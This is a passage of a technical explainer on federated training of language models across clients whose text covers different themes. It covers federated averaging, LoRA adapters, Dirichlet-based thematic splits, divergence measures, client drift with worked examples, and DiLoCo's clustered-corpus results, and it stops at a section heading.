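# Federated training of language models when each client's data covers a different theme: effects on quality and privacy

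## What is federated training, and how can clients differ by theme?

In federated training, many parties, called clients, train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A client can be a phone, a person, a hospital or a company. A coordinating computer, called the server, sends the clients copies of the model. They train their copies on their own data and send back only the changes in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines the changes into a new shared model and sends that out again. Each cycle is called a round, and a training run takes from ten to several hundred rounds.

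When clients train a language model together, their text can cover different subjects. A hospital's notes are about patients, a law firm's files are about contracts, and one person's chats with an assistant are mostly about that person's job and hobbies. Each client's copy of the model learns from its own subjects, and the server has to combine the copies into one model.

### Next-token training and perplexity

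A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software called a tokenizer splits the text into them before training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. Any client with text can take part without labeling it, because the text already contains the correct answers.

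Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/4 at one position and 1/16 at the next, its average loss is $\ln 8$ and its perplexity is 8, the same as for a uniform guess among eight tokens.

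Perplexities are comparable only if they are measured with the same tokenizer and test text. *FedLore* (2026), a study of a method that saves memory and communication, keeps both fixed and scores every shared model on one common validation corpus. When clients have different subjects, it also matters whose text is used for testing. In *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge*, Khan, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) test on both a general set and a held-out fifth of each client's own text. These two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, because a model that a client trains alone on tax questions may do well on those and badly on everything else.

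### One round of federated averaging

The basic method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017. Lin, He and colleagues (2021), in *FedNLP*, an early benchmark for federated training on text, set out a round roughly like this:

1. The server picks the clients $S$ for round $t$ and sends them the current shared model $w^{t}$.
2. Each client $k$ takes a number of local steps. In one step it draws a small batch of its own text, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves its weights a little the opposite way.
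3. The client sends back its update, $\Delta_k = w_k - w^{t}$, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received.
4. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the shared model:

$$w^{t+1} = w^{t} + \frac{\sum_{k \in S} p_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S} p_k}$$

The usual weight $p_k$ is $n_k$, the number of training examples that client $k$ holds. Every client started the round from the same $w^{t}$, so the starting point cancels and the formula becomes a plain weighted average of the clients' models:

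$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S} n_k$$

The smallest real case, *GuidaPA* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), has two clients. It describes a chatbot for the Italian public administration trained on the manuals and FAQs of two government platforms, one for radio broadcasters and one for telecoms operators. The radio client has 32 question-and-answer samples and the telecoms client has 45, so the server gives them weights of about 0.42 and 0.58 when it averages their models. Suppose a parameter in the shared model starts at 1.00. If training moves it to 1.10 on the radio client and 0.95 on the telecoms client, the server's average is 1.01, and most of what each client learned about that parameter is lost.

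FedAvg is designed to minimise a weighted sum of the clients' losses, so the choice of weights determines how much each client's subject counts. When clients are weighted by data size, one with a great deal of text about a single subject dominates the sum. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Gounley and Hanson, 2026) instead defines the objective as a simple average in which each client counts equally, however much text it has.

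Clients take many local steps in a round because sending a model back and forth takes a lot of bandwidth. *FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps in most of its experiments, *FedLore* uses fifty, and *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 to 256. The last of these studies Mamba2, a language model that reads text through a running memory, where most models use attention. Others count in epochs, or full passes through the client's data. Khan and colleagues use five per round, so a client with ten times as much text takes ten times as many steps. The more steps clients take alone, the further their models move apart, which is called client drift.

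### Phones and institutions, pre-training and fine-tuning

Researchers distinguish two kinds of federation. In cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other personal devices. There may be thousands or millions of them, each with little text, and they come and go, so the server samples a few for each round (Khan and colleagues simulate 100 clients and draw ten at a time). In cross-silo federation, the clients are a small number of institutions, such as hospitals or companies, and typically all of them take part in every round. Each institution's dataset covers many people (Wang and colleagues describe silos that each hold thousands to tens of thousands of texts from individuals), so it can have a clear theme even if those people have little in common. This makes a large difference for privacy, because protecting "the client" means protecting one person in cross-device federation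 and a whole organisation's records in cross-silo federation.

The other distinction is where training starts. Pre-training starts from random weights and needs a great deal of broad text. Piaseczny and colleagues do this with small Mamba2 models on four clients. Charles, Mitchell and colleagues had already done it in *Towards Federated Foundation Models* (2023), with models of hundreds of millions and about a billion weights. Fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained model with much less text, usually through instruction tuning, in which each training example pairs a request with a good response. Ye and colleagues, for example, start from Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights. The pre-trained model has learned the language and most of the subjects before the first round, so a result from one setting can't be assumed to hold in the other.

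Fine-tuning in a federation nearly always relies on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The client leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original. For an input $x$ the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + B A x$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. Together, $B$ and $A$ form the LoRA adapter, which has $r(d+k)$ numbers, while the full matrix has $dk$. At rank 16, which Ye and colleagues use, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. Clients train and send only the adapters, and the server averages them weighted by data size, as it would average whole models. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction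 Tuning for Large Language Models*.

Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately is not quite the same as averaging the changes they produce. For example, if both matrices are single numbers, one client might end with $B = A = 1$ and another with $B = A = -1$. Each client's product $BA$ adds 1 to the weight, but the averaged factors are both 0, so the shared adapter adds nothing. Real clients begin each round from the same adapter, so complete cancellation is unlikely, but some mismatch remains as long as clients take several steps between averaging rounds.

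Federated models are usually compared with two baselines. In local training, a client trains alone on its own data. In centralised training, a single model learns from all the clients' data pooled in one place, and federation exists to avoid that pooling. Khan and colleagues call centralised training an upper bound on performance and local training a lower bound. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) treats both as empirical references, not theoretical bounds. This is the safer reading, because a client with plenty of text on an unusual subject is not guaranteed to gain by joining. Studies also use "centralised" differently. In *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* it means one pooled model for each task, while in *GuidaPA* it means a single model trained on both platforms' documents.

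### How researchers build a thematic split

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when every client's text is a random draw from the same mixture. For example, shuffling a million documents and dealing them out to clients gives IID data. Any other data is non-IID. Clients may differ in how much text they have, in language, in the length of their messages or in the quality of their writing. A thematic split is a kind of non-IID data in which one or a few subjects dominate each client's text.

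Researchers rarely have access to thousands of real private datasets, so they simulate the clients with a public corpus. They usually give every document a theme, then decide which client gets which documents.

The easiest way to give clients different themes is to divide text by source. Piaseczny and colleagues take six domains from RedPajama, an open collection of pre-training text that includes arXiv papers, GitHub code and Wikipedia. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much the clients differ. At $\beta = 0$ all four clients have the same mix of domains, and at $\beta = 1$ each client has one domain to itself. The researchers also test $\beta = 0.7$. Four clients cannot cover six domains one to one, so they repeat every experiment with four different assignments. Source is only a rough proxy for topic, because GitHub differs from Wikipedia in form at least as much as in topic, and Wikipedia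 alone covers nearly every topic.

Clients can also be defined by much finer sources. Charles and colleagues treat each web domain in C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, as a client, which gives 15.6 million clients with a median of 815 words each. They do the same with Wikipedia articles (6.5 million clients, median 198 words) and books (18,000 clients, median 52,000 words). A client that holds one encyclopedia article has a single theme but very little text to train on, while one that holds a newspaper's website has plenty of text on many subjects.

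When a dataset comes with categories, researchers use those as themes. Wang and colleagues sort abstracts from PubMed, the medical literature database, by five subject headings such as Diseases or Chemicals and Drugs, and sort Yelp reviews by type of business. They write each client's theme mix as a vector of counts, one per category. They also point out that two clients can differ within a category, which the counts don't show. Categories can also overlap, since an abstract can have several headings.

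Some federated studies split instruction data by task rather than by subject. *MoE Router-Guided Clustering for Heterogeneous Federated Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses four categories: text classification, question answering, information extraction and summarisation. Qin and colleagues split Dolly-15K, a public set of 15,000 instructions, by its eight instruction categories. A client that only summarises may have the same news stories as a client that only classifies, so results on these splits are evidence about clients with different tasks, and only indirectly about clients with different subjects.

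Ordinary text has no categories, so researchers compute them. Lin and colleagues run every example through Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that those with similar meanings are close together. They then apply k-means, which sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest group centre and updating the centres. Each example's group serves as its theme. The method works on any text, but the themes depend on what the embedding model separates, which can be style or length as well as subject.

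Clients' themes can also be assigned with a topic model. Khan and colleagues use latent Dirichlet allocation to split the Penn Treebank, a small and much-used corpus of Wall Street Journal text. This model treats each topic as a distribution over words and each document as a mixture of topics, and infers both from which words tend to occur together. They then give each of 100 clients its own mix of topics. The training corpus has about 929,000 tokens, so after a fifth is held back, an average client trains on about 7,400, roughly the length of a long magazine article. The themes are also similar, and the paper gives the example of one client with finance and another with corporate earnings. Because all the text comes from a business newspaper, these clients differ much less than clients with medical and legal text would.

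### The Dirichlet dial

Once every document has a theme, somebody has to decide how mixed the clients are. The standard tool is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose every draw is a list of shares that add up to one. With $K$ themes and the same concentration parameter $\alpha$ for each, the probability density of a mix $q$ is

$$p(q_1,\dots,q_K) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} q_i^{\alpha-1}$$

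When $\alpha$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the density is highest where some shares are close to zero. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the density is highest at the even mix. The researcher draws one list of shares for each client and gives the client documents in those proportions.

Take three themes (medicine, law and cooking) and three clients with 1,000 documents each. Draws at a low and a high setting could look like this:

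| | Medicine | Law | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$, client A | 960 | 40 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, client B | 1 | 0 | 999 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, client C | 310 | 0 | 690 |
| $\alpha = 50$, client A | 345 | 318 | 337 |
| $\alpha = 50$, client B | 290 | 362 | 348 |
| $\alpha = 50$, client C | 371 | 320 | 309 |

At a setting of 0.1, about two clients in three have more than 90 per cent of their text on a single theme, and the rest look like client C. At 1, every possible mix is equally likely, and only about three clients in a hundred pass 90 per cent. At 50, a client's share of any theme typically stays within about four percentage points of a third, which is close to IID. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* tests settings of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 50, plus an endpoint where every client has only one task.

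How specialised clients are depends on the number of themes, $K$, as well as on $\alpha$. The chance that two documents from the same client share a theme is, on average, $(\alpha+1)/(K\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 60 per cent for three themes but 14 per cent for twenty, at which point a client is hardly specialised. So whether the 0.5 that Khan and colleagues chose produces focused clients depends on how many topics their model had.

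Papers also define $\alpha$ differently, so the same printed value can mean highly skewed clients in one paper and fairly balanced clients in another. Lin and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by a list of prior shares that adds up to one. With twenty labels, their $\alpha = 1$ puts only 0.05 on each label, and two documents from one client have the same label about 53 per cent of the time. If each label gets the full 1 instead, that falls to under 10 per cent.

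*FedLore* reverses the direction of the draw, grouping C4 documents by source and randomly drawing how each group is divided among 20 clients. Small parameter values produce clients that differ in size as well as theme, because a client may get a large piece of several groups or of none. *FedLore* also packs each client's documents into training sequences separately, so no sequence mixes text from two clients.

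### Measuring how different two clients are

A split also needs a measurement that does not depend on how somebody built it. The common approach treats each client as a probability distribution, either over themes or over words, and computes a distance between the distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, as researchers define it in *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024), compares both distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

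$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{M(z)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z Q(z)\log\frac{Q(z)}{M(z)}$$

It is symmetric and always finite, even when one client never uses a word that the other uses constantly. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for identical clients to 1 for clients with no word in common. Its square root is a true distance, meaning that the direct route between two clients is never longer than a detour through a third. In *Dialectometric analysis of language variation in Twitter* (2017) the researchers use this root to compare word choice. The Hellinger distance does a similar job with square roots of probabilities:

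$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_z \big(\sqrt{P(z)}-\sqrt{Q(z)}\big)^2}$$

In a toy example, half of a medical client's words are "dose" and half are "the", while half of a legal client's words are "court" and half are "the". The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clients is 0.5, the share of each client's text that the other lacks. Its square root is 0.71, as is the Hellinger distance. Papers use "Jensen-Shannon" for both the divergence and its square root, so a reported value of 0.5 is ambiguous on its own.

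Lin and colleagues compute the divergence between label shares for every pair among 100 clients and map the results, which makes the effect of the Dirichlet parameter easy to see. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues apply both measures to the language of their two public-administration clients, over single words and longer word sequences. They report moderate divergence, larger for short sequences than for long ones, and attribute it to the two platforms sharing an administrative style but using different terminology.

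The first half of that finding is plausible, but the trend with length is strange. Removing the last word from every three-word sequence leaves the two-word sequences, apart from a few at the ends of texts, and discarding information cannot make two distributions look more different. A distance computed from plain counts should therefore stay level or grow as the sequences get longer. The reported fall must come from another choice in the calculation or from those text endings, which matter more than usual when the average question is ten tokens long. The samples are also tiny, at roughly 1,200 and 1,600 tokens, and two random halves of one manual would show some distance at that size too.

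Comparing clients by their whole texts does not work, because two clients almost never hold the same full sequence. Piaseczny and colleagues use such a measure in their theory, the total variation distance between clients' distributions over entire sequences. They list as a limitation that it stays near its maximum however researchers divide the data, and they suggest a token-level measure instead.

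### Which splits look like real users

Ye and colleagues argue that earlier studies of federated large language models missed the properties of data from real users because they simulated clients by artificially splitting centralised datasets. Their benchmark instead splits data by person. Fed-WildChat, for instance, groups conversations between people and ChatGPT by IP address and keeps the addresses with at least 200 samples, which leaves 100 clients and about 53,000 samples. Another of their datasets has 237 users of a chatbot comparison site, with an average of 26 samples each.

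To see whether these clients have themes, the researchers embedded the samples of ten clients per dataset and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE. Each client's samples tend to cluster, and different clients occupy different regions, which is evidence that people's themes differ. The plot is a poor guide to how sharply the themes separate, because t-SNE distorts distances and exaggerates gaps. Themes probably overlap, since a nurse and a programmer ask a chatbot about different things at work but both ask it to fix an email. Qin and colleagues base their method on a similar assumption, that clients' data is partly redundant because it all comes from one wider distribution.

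Splits that give each client a single domain have no such common ground and are best treated as a stress test. They most closely resemble institutions that work in separate fields, but judging by *GuidaPA*, whose two offices share the language of Italian bureaucracy, they overstate the differences even there. A Dirichlet split with a moderate $\alpha$ lets themes mix within a client, but it draws every client's mix from the same distribution, which people's interests need not follow.

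Splitting by user also has flaws. An IP address can stand for a household or an entire office, and one person may appear under several. The cut-off at 200 samples removes people who use a chatbot only occasionally, presumably the majority.

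## Why do clients with different themes pull the shared model apart?

If every client took only one local step per round, it would not matter how the text was divided. Suppose client $k$ has loss $f_k$ and weight $p_k$, so that the joint loss is $f = \sum_k p_k f_k$. Each client takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ from the shared weights $w$, and the server averages the results:

$$\sum_k p_k\big(w - \eta\nabla f_k(w)\big) = w - \eta\nabla f(w)$$

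With plain gradient descent, averaging one step from each client, weighted by data size, gives exactly the step that centralised training would take on the pooled text. The match is not exact with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because Adam rescales each parameter's step by its recent gradients, and averaging rescaled gradients gives a different result from rescaling their average.

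The equality fails from the second local step on, because each client then computes its gradient at a point no other client has visited. Each client keeps reducing its own loss until the round ends. *SCAFFOLD* (2019), which proposed a correction, attributes client drift to clients moving toward their own optima, whose average is generally not the optimum of the clients' average loss.

### Two clients and one parameter

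Take a model with a single parameter $w$ and two equally weighted clients. Client A has loss $\frac12 w^2$, which is lowest at 0. Client B has loss $\frac12\cdot 4(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1 and curves four times as steeply, so B suffers more from an error of the same size. The joint loss is half the sum:

$$f(w) = \tfrac14 w^2 + (w-1)^2 = 0.2 + 1.25\,(w-0.8)^2$$

The joint optimum is therefore 0.8, nearer to B's, with a loss of 0.20.

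Now run FedAvg with a step size of 0.1. A's gradient is $w$, so each step multiplies A's distance from 0 by 0.9. B's gradient is $4(w-1)$, so each step multiplies B's distance from 1 by 0.6. After $E$ local steps from the shared value $w$, the clients hold

$$w_A = 0.9^E\, w, \qquad w_B = 1 - 0.6^E(1-w)$$

Training has settled when averaging gives back the value the clients started from, $w = \frac12(w_A + w_B)$. Solving for $w$ gives the fixed point:

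$$w = \frac{1-0.6^E}{(1-0.9^E) + (1-0.6^E)}$$

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Joint loss there | Distance to that point left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.201 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.214 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.248 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.501 | 0.312 | 0.3% |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.3125 | 0% |

With one step, each client moves in proportion to its gradient, so B's steeper loss gives it more influence. After many steps, both clients have reached their own optima, so the server averages 0 and 1 regardless of how steep each loss is.

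The shared model can look stable while the clients pull it in different directions. At ten steps it settles at 0.604, but in every round client A's copy moves to 0.211 and client B's to 0.998, and averaging them gives 0.604 again.

The last column shows how much extra steps speed up training. If both versions start at 0, the joint loss after one round is 0.31 with ten steps and 0.65 with one. The one-step version only overtakes in the fifth round, so the ten-step version is better when there is very little communication, despite its bias. Smaller steps reduce the bias but lose the speed advantage. Ten steps of size 0.01 settle at 0.778, almost the right answer, but they close only 22 per cent of the remaining distance per round, compared with 25 per cent for a single step of 0.1.

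### When does drift do harm?

Clients can disagree a great deal without any bias. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, works out the general case for quadratic losses like the two above. Along a direction where a client's loss has curvature $h$, $E$ local steps multiply the client's starting gradient by

$$q(h) = \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^E}{h}$$

With one local step ($E=1$), the factor multiplying each client's gradient is $\eta$, whatever the curvature of its loss. With more steps, the factor is smaller for losses with higher curvature. At the joint optimum of the example, A's gradient is $+0.8$ and B's is $-0.8$, so they cancel. When clients take more than one local step, FedAvg shrinks B's gradient more than A's because B's loss has higher curvature. The two then no longer cancel, and the shared model moves towards A.

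If both clients' losses had the same curvature, the factor would be the same for both, and FedAvg would settle at the joint optimum after any number of local steps, however far apart the clients' own optima were. FedAvg misses the joint optimum because the direction in which a client pulls the model is linked to the curvature of its loss.

The example has the strongest possible link. Suppose all curvatures lie between $\mu$ and $L$, and let $\zeta_*$ be the typical size of the clients' gradients at the joint optimum. Wang shows that clients who train all the way to their own optima can shift the result by at most $\zeta_*(L-\mu)/(2\mu L)$. In the example, this bound is $0.8 \times 3/8 = 0.3$, which equals the distance from 0.8 to 0.5. Most real federations should shift by less than their bound.

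### A convergence bound, term by term

A language model's loss is not quadratic or even convex, so there is no formula for where FedAvg settles. Theorists instead bound how steep the joint loss still is at the shared model, averaged over $T$ rounds. With $m$ equally weighted clients that all take part in every round, and a small enough step size, such bounds typically look like this, up to constant factors:

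$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(w^t)\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{f(w^0)-f^*}{\eta E T} \;+\; \frac{\eta L\sigma^2}{m} \;+\; \eta^2L^2(E-1)\big(\sigma^2 + E\zeta^2\big)$$

Here $f^*$ is the lowest possible joint loss, $L$ is an upper bound on how sharply any client's loss curves, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance from computing gradients on small batches. The heterogeneity constant $\zeta^2$ is an upper bound, at any point in training, on $\sum_k p_k\|\nabla f_k - \nabla f\|^2$, which measures how far clients' gradients differ from the joint gradient.

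The first term is the starting error, which falls as the clients do more training in total. The second is sampling noise, which averages out over more clients and falls with the step size. The third is the error from drift, which is zero at one local step because of the factor $E-1$. The first part of this drift term comes from noise along each client's own path and would remain if all clients had identical data. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (2024) also finds that the bias in FedAvg's final point has one part due only to gradient noise and another due to heterogeneity.

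The heterogeneity part grows with $E(E-1)$. Going from 64 local steps to 256 at the same step size makes it about 16 times larger, and extra rounds or clients do nothing to reduce it. A smaller step size does, at the price of slower progress. When the step size is chosen to balance the terms, there is a limit on how many local steps are worth taking. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, give it as proportional to

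$$\frac{T^{1/3}}{\big(f(w^0)-f^*\big)^{1/3}\,\zeta^{4/3}\,m}$$

Doubling the disagreement $\zeta$ cuts the useful number of local steps by a factor of about 2.5. The useful number of local steps doubles only if training runs for eight times as many rounds.

### Why the bounds say little about real losses

These bounds hold for the worst losses that fit the constants, and they limit a squared gradient, which does not translate into perplexity. The constants can also be very pessimistic. Piaseczny and colleagues derive a similar bound for a single layer of the kind used in Mamba2, calculating limits on gradients and curvature from the layer's weights. They then checked those limits on synthetic sequences. In 1.3 million gradient checks, no gradient was larger than a thousandth of its limit, and no curvature estimate was larger than about a 14,000th of its limit. The heterogeneity term contains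 the squares of both limits, so replacing them with the measured values would shrink it more than $10^{14}$-fold.

$\zeta$ also counts every disagreement between clients as harmful, including those that cancel when the server averages. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022) proposes starting all clients at the joint optimum, letting them take their local steps, and measuring how far the average moves. In the two-client example with ten steps, A moves down by 0.52 and B up by 0.20, so the average moves down by 0.16.

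The researchers measured this on two real datasets split by user, one of handwritten characters and one for next-word prediction on Stack Overflow, the programming question site. Individual clients drifted further as they took more steps, but their average drift stayed close to zero. At two points midway through training on the handwriting data, the standard estimate was about ten times the actual effect, and both levelled off with more steps instead of growing quadratically as in the theory.

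In a model where clients have different inputs but the same rule connects inputs to outputs, the clients' optima differ only because each client has a finite, noisy sample. This noise is unrelated to the curvature of their losses, so it averages out across many clients.

Text fits this model fairly well, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the output. A contract and a medical note differ mostly in which contexts appear. Clients' data truly conflicts only when the same context has different continuations. After "The charge was", a lawyer's files might continue with "dismissed" and a physicist's with "negative". Earlier text usually makes clear which word fits, so such conflicts should occur mostly at the start of documents and in models too small to use the context well. The conflict is harder to resolve when two people want different answers to the same request, because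 nothing in the request distinguishes them.

Stack Overflow is a gentle test of all this. Its users ask about different languages and tools, but they all write about programming.

### What different subjects have in common

Most tokens in any English text are common words and punctuation, and clients with different subjects learn much the same things from them. Much of the research on drift comes from image classification, where a client may have no pictures at all of most classes, as if a client's text never contained the word "the". Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *WHERE to Generate Matters*, split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 20 clients. FedAvg's accuracy fell from 67 per cent to 56 and then 39 as the Dirichlet parameter went from 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.05. At 0.05, adding artificial images only for the classes each client lacked raised accuracy from 39 per cent to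 67. Spreading the same number of images evenly over all classes raised it only to 55, which suggests that the missing classes were the main cause of the drop.

Specialist words are rarer, and there the danger is dilution. Suppose a parameter matters only for a drug name that client B uses and A never does. A's loss is then flat in that parameter, so A leaves it alone. In the two-client formula, A's term $1-0.9^E$ becomes zero and FedAvg settles at 1, exactly what B wants. It gets there more slowly, since averaging with an unchanged copy halves B's progress in each round. If B is one of 100 equally weighted clients and all take part, the shared model covers about one per cent of the remaining distance per round, or 63 per cent after 100 rounds. A short run can therefore fail to learn a rare subject without any clients being in conflict. (Real clients are not entirely indifferent, because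 they lower the drug name's probability wherever the model wrongly offers it in their own text.)

There is also evidence that themes do conflict. In Piaseczny and colleagues' Mamba2 runs, holding clients close to the shared model lowered perplexity about twice as much when each client had a single domain as when all had the same mix. The benefit with identical mixes suggests that some of the drift is unrelated to themes, but the larger benefit with separate domains is hard to explain if common grammar makes the clients agree.

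### Pre-trained starting points

Starting from a pre-trained model could lower the starting error, the curvature $L$ or the disagreement $\zeta$ in the bound. Nguyen and colleagues compared random and pre-trained starts on four datasets, two of them text. They trained DistilGPT2, a small transformer, on Stack Overflow, and a small model that reads words character by character on Reddit comments. On all four datasets, the gap between IID and non-IID clients was much smaller with a pre-trained start.

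They looked at each of the possible reasons. The starting loss was often lower, but one pre-trained image model began with a loss of 6.58 against 4.17 for random weights and still converged faster. For curvature, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the steepest curvature of the loss in any direction, at the start of training:

| Dataset | Random start | Pre-trained start |
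|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 4,843 | 662 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 356 | 26 |
| Reddit (text) | 1,310 | 647 |
| Stack Overflow (text) | 185 | 151 |

Lower curvature should reduce the bias, because when $\eta h$ is small the factor $q(h)$ is nearly the same for every client. Curvature falls sevenfold or more on images, but only twofold on Reddit and by 18 per cent on Stack Overflow. A flatter loss is therefore a good explanation for the image results but a weak one for the only transformer language model in the comparison.

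Clients' updates also pointed in more similar directions when training started from pre-trained weights than when it started from random weights, where the updates were almost at right angles to each other. The researchers measured this only on CIFAR-10.

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2023) reach a different conclusion about the mechanism in *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning*. Pre-training cut the gap between federated and centralised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 9.0 points to 2.5. They then split each round's change in accuracy into the part due to local training and the part due to averaging. Local training lowered accuracy on the joint test set whether the model started from pre-trained or random weights, so clients still drifted with pre-training. But averaging recovered more accuracy from a pre-trained start, and the result depended less on how much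 weight each client received in the average. Pre-trained models also ended up in the same low-loss region after training on differently skewed clients, while models that started from random weights ended up in separate and often worse regions.

The two findings are compatible, since clients can move in broadly the same direction and still each forget the classes they lack. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) supports Nguyen and colleagues, finding that clients' networks represent images more similarly after local training if they began pre-trained. *TCT* (2022) found that FedAvg still suffers from heterogeneity with a pre-trained network, so pre-training is a partial remedy at best. All of this evidence is from images.

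*Practical Takes on Federated Learning with Pretrained Language Models* (Agarwal, Rezagholizadeh and Parthasarathi, 2023) compared federated with centralised training on three text tasks. For labelling names in text, the gap between the two was 9.8 points when models started from random weights and 1.5 when they started from pre-trained ones. For summarisation, the gap shrank from 3.2 to 2.1, though the random-start models were close to useless. For sentiment, it hardly changed, from 1.4 to 1.3. The clients in that study differ more in how many examples they hold than in subject, so the results provide little direct evidence about the effect of themes.

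A small gap between federated and centralised training may mean that neither taught the model much. When the researchers dropped the smaller clients, removing up to 55 per cent of the training data, the pre-trained models did about as well as before. The researchers suspect that such models learn little from the clients. If so, the small gap would not carry over to clients whose subjects the model did not already know.

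There is less evidence that larger models reduce this problem. The idea is that a larger model can store different subjects in different weights, so learning one disturbs the others less. *FedYolo* (2023) found that larger pre-trained transformers lost less performance when clients' data differed, and Chen and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks helped more in federated training once they were pre-trained. Both studies used images and pre-trained weights, so neither shows that size alone would protect a language model trained from scratch.

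Starting from a pre-trained model may also help least for clients with the most unusual data. Chen and colleagues tested this approach on chest X-rays, where pre-training on ordinary photographs gave 69.1 per cent accuracy, against 68.9 per cent from random weights. Pre-training on computer-generated fractals gave 74.8 per cent. Fractals look no more like lungs than photographs do, so the difference between the photographs and the clients' data can't be the whole reason the photographs helped so little.

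## How much quality is lost when a model is pre-trained on data split by theme?

The best-known experiment found no loss. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) sorted a web corpus by content and gave each of eight clients one part. The shared model finished with a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.08 when each client had a random part. In other experiments, federated perplexity ranged from about the same as with centralised training to more than twice as high, though the split by theme explains only part of that range.

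### The clustered web corpus in DiLoCo

DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. Google DeepMind developed it to train one model across several computing sites with slow connections between them, so privacy was not the aim. The method is FedAvg with two changes. Clients train with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and they take 500 local steps per round. The server averages their updates into $\Delta^t$, but it also keeps a running total $v$ of earlier rounds' movement. This is Nesterov momentum, which in its usual form is

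$$v^{t+1} = \mu v^t + \Delta^t, \qquad w^{t+1} = w^t + \eta_s\big(\Delta^t + \mu v^{t+1}\big)$$

The researchers settled on $\mu = 0.9$ and $\eta_s = 0.7$. With these values, momentum amplifies updates that stay consistent across rounds. If the clients' average update were the same in every round, the server would eventually move the shared model by seven times that update per round, compared with about 1.03 times if the update reversed direction every round.

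Server momentum does not remove the bias that comes from drift. The clients' updates cancel at the point where FedAvg settles, so the momentum decays to zero. In the earlier example of two clients with one parameter and ten local steps, a server with momentum would still settle at 0.604 instead of 0.8.

To give clients themes, Douillard and colleagues passed the C4 web corpus through a pre-trained model, took the vectors from its last layer and grouped them with k-means, one cluster per client. The clusters differed in size, strikingly so when there were 64, so the server weighted each update by the client's number of examples. For comparison, they also divided the corpus at random. These are the perplexities of a 150-million-parameter model on C4 validation text:

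| Clients | Clustered shards | Random shards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.18 | 15.23 |
| 8 | 15.02 | 15.08 |
| 16 | 14.91 | 15.02 |
| 64 | 14.96 | 14.95 |

The two columns differ by at most 0.11, and the clustered version does better in three of the four rows. With only one figure per setting, differences this small could be noise. Perplexity falls in both columns as clients are added because each new client trains for the full number of steps on additional text, so larger federations also use more computing power.

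Training on random shards converged faster early on, and the clustered run caught up only towards the end. In a shorter run, clustering would have produced a worse model.

DiLoCo scored 15.02 (lower is better), which beat one centralised run but not another. The run it beat used the same amount of text in batches eight times the normal size and scored 15.30. The other used normal batches for eight times as many steps and scored 14.72, but took eight times as long.

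Clustering did pull the clients' updates in different directions. The researchers measured wider angles between updates from clustered shards than between those from random ones, and wider angles with eight clusters than with four. Averaging evidently cancelled most of these differences, as it did for the Stack Overflow users in the previous section.

### Why this is weaker evidence than it looks

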